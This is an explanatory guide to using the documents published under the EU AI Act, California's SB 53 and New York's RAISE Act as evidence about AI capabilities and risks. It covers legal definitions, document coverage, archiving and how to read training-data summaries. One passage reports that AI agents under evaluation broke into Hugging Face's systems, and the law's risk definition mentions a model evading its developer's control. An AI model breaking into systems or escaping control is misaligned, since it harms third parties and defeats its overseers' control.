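# Using the documents published under AI transparency laws as evidence for AI assessments

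## What the transparency laws publish and who uses it

AI transparency laws require companies that develop AI models to publish certain documents. The most important of these laws for advanced AI are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The documents are summaries of the data used to train a model, frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and reports on newly released models. A public EU database of high-risk AI systems is to follow. The European Commission presents the data summaries mainly as a way to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while California's legislature had the government and the general public in mind. Anyone may read the documents, so outsiders can also use them to try to learn what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, although this was not the drafters' main concern.

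### Who assesses AI, and on whose evidence

An assessor is a person or body that judges AI capabilities and risks from collected evidence. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 90 people reviewed the research on general-purpose AI. The UN General Assembly set up another assessor in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts. The panel released its first assessment, *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Some governments also run institutes that test models themselves, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

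All of them depend on developers, to different degrees. Anyone can question a released model and score its answers, but outsiders cannot see what data it was trained on, how it behaved before the company added safeguards, or what the company's unreleased models can do. A testing institute can get more access if developers agree to give it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and the US government's scheme for such access, created in June 2026, is voluntary. A panel that reviews evidence but runs no tests has even less direct access to the models.

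According to UN News (2026), members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI found that the companies building AI conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, then made a similar criticism of the panel, whose own claims about capabilities rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. The criticism is fair, and it means an assessor has to tell readers which claims rest on a company's word. It does not show that the developers' figures are wrong, and for some questions no other figures exist.

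A legal duty to publish changes the value of a company's word in a limited way. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That prohibition covers blog posts as much as required documents, so it gives the required documents no special credibility. The larger gain is that a company must now publish on certain topics by a certain time, whether or not the news is good.

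### The definitions that decide who publishes

A handful of legal terms settle which companies have to publish anything.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems or applications. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission added a working threshold in its guidelines. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model meets the threshold if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language.

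California's compute threshold is a thousand times higher than Europe's. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Many mid-sized models therefore need a training-data summary in Europe but no document under SB 53.

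A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework and the results of risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, notes that an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million. Because the threshold depends on revenue, a young laboratory with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and, under SB 53, have to publish only a few basic facts about it.

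Catastrophic risk is the narrowest of the terms. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of these types:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
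- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Shorter accounts of the law tend to leave out parts of this. The committee's own synopsis mentions the 50 deaths but not the injuries. The law does not count information that a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, nor does it count lawful activities of the federal government. The harm must also come from a single incident, so damage that builds up slowly across millions of users is excluded, however large the total. A company can therefore report truthfully that its model poses no catastrophic risk even if the model does serious harm of another kind.

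New York's legislature adopted the same definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk in State Senate bill *S. 8828*. The EU uses a broader concept, systemic risk, which includes negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### Who must publish what, and since when

The table covers the documents that a law requires to be public, alongside the related material that only a regulator receives.

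| Published document | Who must publish | What triggers it | Since when | What goes only to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary (EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d)) | Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, open-source models included | Placing the model on the EU market; an update when further training changes the content | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 at the latest | Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, on request |
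| Entry in the EU database (EU AI Act, Article 49) | Providers of high-risk AI systems in most of the areas the Act lists, and some public bodies that use them | Placing the system on the market or putting it into service | Start of the duty unclear; database expected in the second half of 2027 | Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | A standing duty, with a review every year and publication of material changes within 30 days | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments of models in internal use, normally every three months |
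| Transparency report (SB 53) | All frontier developers for basic facts; large ones also for risk assessments and their results | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | 1 January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| Framework and transparency report (RAISE Act) | The same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | 1 January 2027 | The same two kinds of filing, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

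In December 2026, an assessor can expect to find three of the documents in the table: the European training-data summary and the two that SB 53 requires. New York's will follow within weeks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the state's law in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the separate duty to register in the EU database. Henning observed in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) that this could mean companies have had to register since August 2026 in a database that does not exist yet.

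The documents published under the AI Act and SB 53 hardly overlap. The AI Act requires a public summary of the data used to train a model. Test results go in the technical documentation, which, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers give to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, or to national authorities on request. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from preparing this documentation but must still publish the summary. The documentation for models with systemic risk is also confidential, under the article reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of test results but nothing about training data. CSIS concluded that no US state law covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules. That is true of what companies must do, but readers without a regulator's powers can learn more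 about dangerous capabilities under SB 53, because it is the only one of the two laws that requires companies to publish anything about them.

California's law requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A model that a company uses only in-house therefore needs no report. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of such models. Legislators removed that requirement, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, and companies now send summaries of the assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

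Incident reports are the other gap in the public record. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the case and announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Whether or not the breach met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, any report of it under that law would have gone to the same office and been exempt from public-records requests. The public will see such reports only in an anonymized yearly aggregate, starting in 2027.

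### Commitments, descriptions and results

Published documents contain commitments, descriptions and results, and much of their misuse comes from mistaking one for another. A commitment is something a developer promises to do. A description covers what a model is or what its developer trained it on. A result is the outcome of a test. An imaginary company's statements about the risk of biological weapons can illustrate all three.

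Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company's framework says that outside experts will test every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, an assessor may conclude that the company has publicly committed to this testing. The commitment has some force because SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. But the framework is not evidence that outside experts have tested any particular model. That evidence should come from the transparency report, where the company must summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

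One example of a description is the training-data summary, in which providers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped (smaller companies list 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower). If a site full of virology papers is on the list, the provider collected material from it for training, but the list doesn't show whether the model learned enough from those papers to be useful to anyone. A site's absence doesn't prove much either, because providers can leave out at least 90% of the domains.

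Assessment results come closest to what assessors want. Large frontier developers must summarize the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report. Our imaginary company might report that its model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk. An assessor could cite this as evidence that one version of the model stayed below a threshold the company defined in its framework, in the tests the company ran. The result would not be enough to claim that the model is safe, or safer than a rival's model that crossed a different threshold.

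The sorting has to be done sentence by sentence. Companies may include the transparency report in a system card, which is their own longer account of a model's tests and safeguards, and one page of the card can contain all three.

### Informative, comparable, complete

How much a published document is worth to an assessor comes down to three tests.

A published statement is informative if it changes what an assessor should believe. Even a true statement is uninformative if the company would have made it anyway. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model exceeds some danger threshold, and the developer reports that it does not. If the developer's tests clear 95% of harmless models and wrongly clear 5% of dangerous ones, the chance that this model is dangerous drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. If the tests wrongly clear 40% of dangerous models, the chance drops only to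 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If the company would have published the same sentence whatever the tests found, the chance stays at 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why a bare "below threshold" is weak evidence without some account of how hard the testers tried. They also suggest that an admission of failure will usually be more informative than a pass, since few companies would publish one without cause.

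Documents are comparable if an assessor can set two developers' answers side by side. The laws differ by design in how far they allow this. Every provider must fill in the Commission's template for the training-data summary, which has the same headings and broad size ranges for all. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Each company picks its own thresholds and tests, so two reports can be informative about their own models but give no basis for ranking the models against each other.

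A set of documents is complete if the required documents exist and the required fields are filled in. The fields are easier to check, although SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can. An assessor of catastrophic risk can still learn almost nothing from a complete set, because a frontier developer below the revenue threshold satisfies the law by publishing a web address, a means of contact, a release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

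Coverage is the share of models that should have a document for which one can be found. It is harder to measure because someone has to know how many models should have one, and that depends on training compute and revenue, which companies do not always disclose. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with the state. The list will help count companies, but it will omit any developer that should have filed and did not.

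## Finding, identifying and archiving the documents

No central register exists for training-data summaries, frontier AI frameworks or transparency reports. Each developer publishes them on its own site under its own titles, so an assessor has to collect them. For two of the three kinds, others have already done much of this work, and their collections are open to anyone. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has collected training-data summaries since January 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) assembled the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Both collectors ran into problems that a newcomer should expect.

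### Start with the models

Assessors need to list the models before they search for documents. A search that starts with documents will mostly find the developers who label and advertise them, and will leave no record of the others. Maynard's blog post *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, written before enforcement began in August 2026, describes finding several summaries by working backwards from an academic survey and from model pages on Hugging Face. The resulting sample of 11 models from seven developers is useful for studying what summaries contain, but it can't be used to calculate what share of models have one.

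Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report the lab's first search, which started from a list of developers instead. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Because they had chosen these six big developers in advance, the absence of summaries was also a result. They then took more models from the European Open Source AI Index. By late January they had four summaries under the proper label, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, plus a Microsoft document without the label.

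The list should include the date each model reached the EU market, because summaries of models from before 2 August 2025 are not due until August 2027. Developers must state this date in the summary. If the summary is missing, the assessor has to rely on the release announcement and note that EU customers may have got access later.

The list for California is less certain because outsiders often cannot tell whether a model passed 10^26 operations. A workable rule is to include every model that a developer with a published framework has deployed since 1 January 2026, and to mark those that look too small to have passed that threshold.

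### Where the documents turn up

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must put the summary in a clearly visible place on its official website by the day the model reaches the EU market, and must also post it wherever it distributes the model. However, the AI Accountability Lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found an OpenAI summary on a generic help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had dedicated pages, but the researchers found them more or less by accident. Bria AI's summary was a PDF on Google Drive, linked from the company's security and compliance page.

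Before calling a document missing, an assessor should have looked in at least these places:

- the repository that holds the model's files, including the file list as well as the front page;
- the developer's legal, compliance and security pages, and its trust portal if it has one;
- the technical report and the system card;
- the help center, with "AI Act" as the search term;
- a web search for "public summary of training content" and for "Article 53(1)(d)".

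The file list matters because a summary may be published under another name, as with Microsoft's Phi-4. Blankvoort and colleagues found its document in the model's repository as a "data summary card". Its structure was close to the Commission's template, and they counted it even though it didn't mention the law. An assessor who required the official label would report four summaries for January, rather than the five identified by content.

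Identifying documents by their content is the better rule, but it needs a minimum requirement. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reproduced everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published by then about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which was one short passage for each model. Such passages belong in the log as near misses because they leave most of the template unanswered.

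Frameworks are easier to find because SB 53 requires large developers to publish them conspicuously on their own websites, but their names vary. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Some developers have more than one. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. An assessor should save them all and note which one the developer presents as its framework under the law.

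Blankvoort and colleagues have recommended that the EU's AI Office host all the training-data summaries on one portal. That would remove most of this work for Europe, though not for California.

### Which models a document covers

A document's title is rarely enough to tell which models it covers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to give the versioned name of each model, the date each one reached the EU market, the summary's version number with links to earlier versions, and the date of the last update. The collection's index should include all of these details, with a visible blank for any the developer left out.

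One summary may cover several models if its content would be identical for each and it names them all. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary covers four versions of its Apertus model in this way. The AI Accountability Lab found that Google published single documents for groups such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", even where the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences, so a single document for a whole family probably omits some.

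In August, OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not owe a second summary unless the two differ significantly. It nevertheless chose to treat such models as separate from then on. An assessor can record that the document names only Luna and list Sol as "possibly covered" without settling the legal question.

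A company that modifies someone else's model must name the original model but only has to describe the data it added. The collection therefore also needs to include the original model's summary, which may not be due until 2027. Until that summary is published, most of the data behind the modified model may have no public description.

### Saving a copy

Developers replace and remove files, so a link is not enough. For every document, the assessor should keep the original file, a plain-text version, the web address, the download date and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Zhu published hashes computed with SHA-256, a standard method, so anyone can download a framework again and check whether the file has changed.

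Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file with a changed one under the same version label or at the same web address. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did this twice each, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Magic once each. Most of the changes were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repair to garbled text, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to models that exceed them. It also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Both versions of Meta's file were labelled 1.1.

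All nine replacements happened before SB 53 took effect. The law's 30-day rule for material changes may have ended the practice, but it does not cover smaller changes, and nobody can detect an unannounced replacement without an earlier copy.

Withdrawn files are a bigger problem because nothing is left to compare. Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has removed the first three from the portal that hosts the document, and Zhu could not retrieve them. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the tiers in all four risk categories in March and changed two thresholds in June. Readers can therefore learn that some of the thresholds that applied to a Claude model released in April have since changed, but they cannot look up the earlier values.

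An assessor's own hash proves that the file has not changed since the assessor hashed it, but not that the developer published it. Saving the same page to the Internet Archive on the same day gives a third party a copy, and 14 of Zhu's files came from the Archive. The Archive usually can't copy pages behind a login, so for a gated portal the best alternative is to have a second person download the file separately.

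It is better to export an interactive page to PDF and hash the PDF, because the hash of the page itself may change at every visit even if the wording stays the same. Blankvoort and colleagues archived all their summaries as PDFs. Hugging Face published its summary for the SmolLM3-3B model as an interactive page, and Maynard ended up copying the text out of the application's source code.

Assessors should first look for the documents on release day, when they are due. Developers who keep training a model on new data must update its summary at least every six months, and sooner if the new data make a material difference. Checking every saved address monthly would catch most changes. When a file has changed, the assessor should follow Zhu's rule and add the new version as a separate entry, leaving the old entry unchanged.

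Assessors can start from the AI Accountability Lab's *Discovered Public Summaries*, which held 44 summaries in late August, each with links to the page where the lab found it and to an archived copy.

### Logging what was not found

A missing document also needs an entry, with the places searched, the search terms and the date. Maynard reported that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published no summaries using the template, but the lab's August list has six from Anthropic, five from Mistral and two from xAI. The companies may have published them in between, just ahead of enforcement, or Maynard may have missed pages that were hard to find. Readers can't tell which without a record of what Maynard searched and when. The entry should read "not found on this date in these places" rather than "not published", because the assessor can defend that weaker claim.

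The dates also show which summaries were late. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 were both on the market by early December 2025 with only a short passage about their data, but both appear in the lab's August list with a proper summary. Anyone counting today would record both models as fully covered, although their summaries were months late.

### Calculating coverage

The AI Accountability Lab counted five summaries in January, 39 on 7 August and 80 in early December. By then its *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed 46 models that should have a summary but for which the lab could find none, up from 20 in August. Coverage seemed to fall from 66% in August, or 39 / (39 + 20), to 63% in December, or 80 / (80 + 46), because the list of missing models grew even faster than the number of summaries. The percentage depends on how widely the lab searched as well as on what developers published.

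The coverage figure is also biased upward. Summaries for models from before August 2025 are not due until August 2027, and in August the lab left models with that deadline out of its count of missing summaries. An older model therefore raises coverage if it has a summary but has no effect if it lacks one. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, and 12 of those describe older models, including Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3. The smallest of these models may fall below the compute threshold and never need a summary. Removing Microsoft's 12 lowers coverage to 60%, and other developers' older models would need the same check.

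The two numbers also measure different things. The 46 are mostly single models, while the 80 are documents, some of which cover several models. Midjourney, for example, has one document for its whole family of image and video models.

The missing list is also incomplete. Neither list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is also absent from both, although the lab had mentioned Kimi K3 in August when it criticized Chinese developers for not publishing summaries. The table shows how much the result changes with choices like these.

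| What is counted | Found | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the lab listed on 7 August | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Everything the lab listed in early December | 80 | 46 | 63% |
| The December list without Microsoft's twelve older models | 68 | 46 | 60% |
| The same, if 20 unlisted models also lack a summary (invented number) | 68 | 66 | 51% |
| OpenAI's listed models only | 7 | 4 | 64% |
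| The same, if Luna's summary also covers GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Anthropic's listed models only | 11 | 6 | 65% |

An assessor cannot currently defend a figure for the whole market, because nobody has a full list of the models on it. It is better to limit the claim to a group of models that can be listed in full. Anthropic's models are a good candidate, since the company publishes separate summaries. The AI Accountability Lab found nine, two of which name two models each, for a total of 11 models. An assessor could write: "In early December 2026, 11 of the 17 Claude models that the AI Accountability Lab lists as needing a training-data summary were named in one." A reader can see what was counted, when, and whose list was used. The assessor should still compare the list with Anthropic's release announcements, in case the lab missed a model.

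The narrower count is also more informative. All six Claude models without a summary are version 4.6 or lower, and every listed model from Opus 4.7 onward has one. Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries at some point and not added them for earlier models. An average of 65% would hide this pattern.

For a claim about several developers, the assessor should choose the developers before searching and count "possibly covered" models separately. Coverage is then a range. OpenAI's, for example, is 64% to 82%, depending on whether two models count as covered. The range matters when comparing companies. The lab lists two Google summaries and 14 models without one, which gives 13% coverage, but Google writes summaries for whole model families, and one of the 14, DiffusionGemma, may belong to a family that already has a summary. The difference between Google's 13% and Anthropic's 65%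 therefore partly reflects how the two companies divide up their documents.

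## Reading a training-data summary

In the notice that accompanies its template, the European Commission lists the groups that a training-data summary should help: copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer may have used, companies that build products on the model, researchers, customers and competitors. It includes researchers because the data may help them judge a model's limitations and risks, so assessors are among the intended readers. However, to protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of data, which is probably what an assessor would most like to know.

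### Model, modalities and size

The opening fields identify the developer, the model and any earlier model that it modifies, mainly so that readers know whom to contact and about what. An assessor can also use them to decide whether old test results still apply. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, so tests of GPT-5.6 can't replace tests of Astra.

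Developers then tick the modalities in the training data: text, image, audio, video or other. Musicians can see whether the data could include their kind of work, and assessors get a hint of which abilities to test. OpenAI ticked text, image, audio and video for Astra. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only text and images. But this field can mislead. Anthropic also writes that speech-to-text models produced some of its synthetic data, so recorded speech may have reached Claude as text.

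The size bands give only a rough idea of how much data a developer used. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, and the top band has no upper limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose the top band. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open Swiss model Apertus 1.5, also uses the top band but gives the actual figure of 17 trillion tokens, though this wasn't required.

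An assessor can use that figure to estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). If each version of Apertus saw all the text once, the version with 8 billion parameters needed about 8 × 10^23 operations, and the one with 70 billion about 7 × 10^24. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would need 6.6 × 10^25 operations for 11 trillion tokens, which is below California's threshold of 10^26, and 6 × 10^26 for 100 trillion tokens, which is above it. All of these models belong in the same band, although their compute differs by a factor of more than 700. Developers don't have to state the number of parameters either.

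Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticized the Commission for settling on broad ranges. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets.

The date of the latest data is probably the most useful field for assessing capabilities. A model can do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. OpenAI collected the last of Astra's data by 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. To rule this out, an assessor needs questions written after that date. If OpenAI trains the model further, the date moves, and the published summary may be up to six months behind. The field also doesn't show how much of the data is recent.

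Developers also describe the languages in the training data, which helps companies that build on a model check how diverse the data is. Anthropic names Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages with less data. An assessor could test whether Claude's safeguards also work in those languages.

### Datasets, websites and users

Developers must name and link every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its modality. If all 17 trillion of Apertus's text tokens had come from public datasets, the threshold would be 510 billion tokens. A million scientific papers, at roughly 10,000 tokens each, come to only 10 billion, so a developer could train on all of them and describe the collection in general terms without naming it. This is a nuisance for copyright holders, but it is worse for an assessor of biological or chemical risk, because the relevant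 knowledge is likely to be in small, specialized collections.

The 3% rule does allow one useful check. OpenAI reports that it used public datasets of text, images, video and audio for Astra, but the only large one it names is text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If no public image dataset exceeded 3% of the total, there must have been at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets of 3% each make only 99%. The same applies to video and audio. That is possible, but the field is more likely to be incomplete. OpenAI also doesn't say which version of Common Crawl it used, so nobody can look up the pages in the archive. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that most developers leave out the version too.

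Developers only have to say whether they have commercially licensed data and in which modalities, so an assessor learns almost nothing about it. The Commission reasoned that the copyright holders know about their own contracts. Developers have to name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. OpenAI describes Astra's other private datasets as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

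The part on web crawling could be the most revealing, because developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. In August the AI Accountability Lab found no developer that had done so. For Astra, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. Anthropic does much the same for Claude Opus 5 and adds that the data include top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". The Commission also recommends that developers tell anyone with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a particular domain, so an assessor could ask about a site that hosts test questions or laboratory protocols. Developers don't have to answer, but the assessor can record a refusal in the log.

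OpenAI reports a crawling period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest material. It may have come from an archive such as Common Crawl, which belongs in a different field of the summary.

The two questions about user data, which serve data protection, are whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. Anthropic answered yes to both. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex, both of which people use to talk to its models. The "no" probably means only that the public had not yet used the model, Astra. Comparing only the yes-or-no answers would therefore show a difference between the two companies that may not exist.

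### Synthetic data, human experts and filtering

Developers must name any model on the market whose output they trained on. The Commission wanted companies to be able to find out whether a competitor had trained on their model's answers to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. An assessor can use the field to trace where a model's abilities may have come from. For Astra, OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. Anthropic names no models but discloses that some of Claude Opus 5's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. This is a rare public sign of how a company uses its unreleased models, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to report on publicly.

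The "other sources" category covers data that fits nowhere else, including data that people create or label for the developer. For example, OpenAI writes that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. This gives an assessor a reason to check how well the model does such work, because a company that pays for this data expects the model to improve, but it isn't evidence that the model did improve.

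The last field relevant to risk covers the removal of illegal content. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized use of protected works. It explicitly excludes from this field the selection of data to make a model more capable. Papers on how viruses spread are legal, so a developer has no reason to report here whether it filtered them out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions biological or chemical material. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filters and classifiers, so readers can't tell whether it used any particular one on Astra's data.

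### Apertus 1.5 and GPT-6 Astra compared

The two summaries appeared less than two months apart.

| Field | Apertus 1.5, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Four named versions | Astra and its later releases |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens; 17 trillion given voluntarily | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Other modalities | Images and audio, both in the middle band | Images, audio and video, all in the top band |
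| Latest data | 28 April 2026, for pretraining | 6 August 2026 |
| Large public datasets | 18, named and linked | Common Crawl, without a version |
| Licensed and other private data | None | Partnerships and unnamed third-party datasets |
| Crawling | "Yes", with no details | Crawler named; kinds of site but no domains |
| User data | None | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | "Yes", with no details | Three models named, others not |
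| Other sources | None | Data from staff, vendors and professionals |
| Illegal content | Toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data | Measures that "may include" several kinds of filter |

OpenAI gives more detail than the Swiss developers on crawling and synthetic data. It also changed the Commission's template by adding a third box, "Other", to the "yes" and "no" options on licensed data, and ticked that box.

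An assessor can follow the links in the Apertus summary. Anyone can download the datasets and search them for test questions or dangerous biology, and the developers have published much of the code that filtered them. An assessor can also use the links to check the summary's own figures. The image datasets contain more than a billion images before filtering, but the developers chose the band of 1 million to 1 billion. Filtering may explain the gap, and an assessor could check this for Apertus but could not do the same for Astra.

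OpenAI's summary also shows little of what is new about Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI calls Astra its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Nothing in the training-data summary would lead a reader to expect this. The paragraph on smaller public datasets is word for word the same as in OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. A statement that stays the same whatever the model can do is uninformative in the sense used earlier.

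The legal duty has produced some new facts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the data sources that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in the Claude 4 system card: public web data, third-party data, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data generated internally. The summary for Claude Opus 5 adds size bands, the use of physical texts, synthetic data from unreleased models, and the possible use of data from employees' work with internal-only models. An assessor could cite each of these, though none reveals much about what Claude can do.

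### How the AI Accountability Lab scores summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed the only published method for grading these documents. They found 54 papers on the quality of technical documentation, used seven of them to list 16 qualities, and chose six of those as dimensions to grade. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

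They then wrote 242 questions, which they call metrics. Thirty are about the document as a whole and the rest are about the template's fields, including 46 on crawling. Each question belongs to one dimension and gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which the evaluators multiply by a weight. For example, the question about whether the developer lists the most relevant domains has a weight of 25, and the one about whether it gives the date of the latest data has a weight of 1. The evaluators exclude questions that don't apply. The result is a percentage and a letter grade from A+ to F.

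One person scored each summary, and a second went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people who scored the summaries independently. The first five results, from January 2026, follow.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
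| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points because it sent readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. Microsoft's document was missing whole parts, and the company answered one question about data by saying only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

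By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries. For transparency, six received an A or A+, nine a B or B+, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. The six with an A or A+ came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha, all small compared with the American laboratories. All six graded OpenAI summaries received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Of Anthropic's eight, seven received a C for transparency and one a C+, and all received a D+ for usefulness. No summary from Google, Meta or xAI received higher than a C+ for either.

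### What the grades measure

The lab's grades are a good guide to whether a copyright holder can use a summary. They are less useful for assessing capability or risk, and some depend on scoring choices that a reader would not guess.

A transparency grade partly measures how simple the training data are, because a developer with little to disclose can get full marks. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data and scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources, mostly by answering "no". A developer that uses many kinds of data has to answer more questions and can lose points on each.

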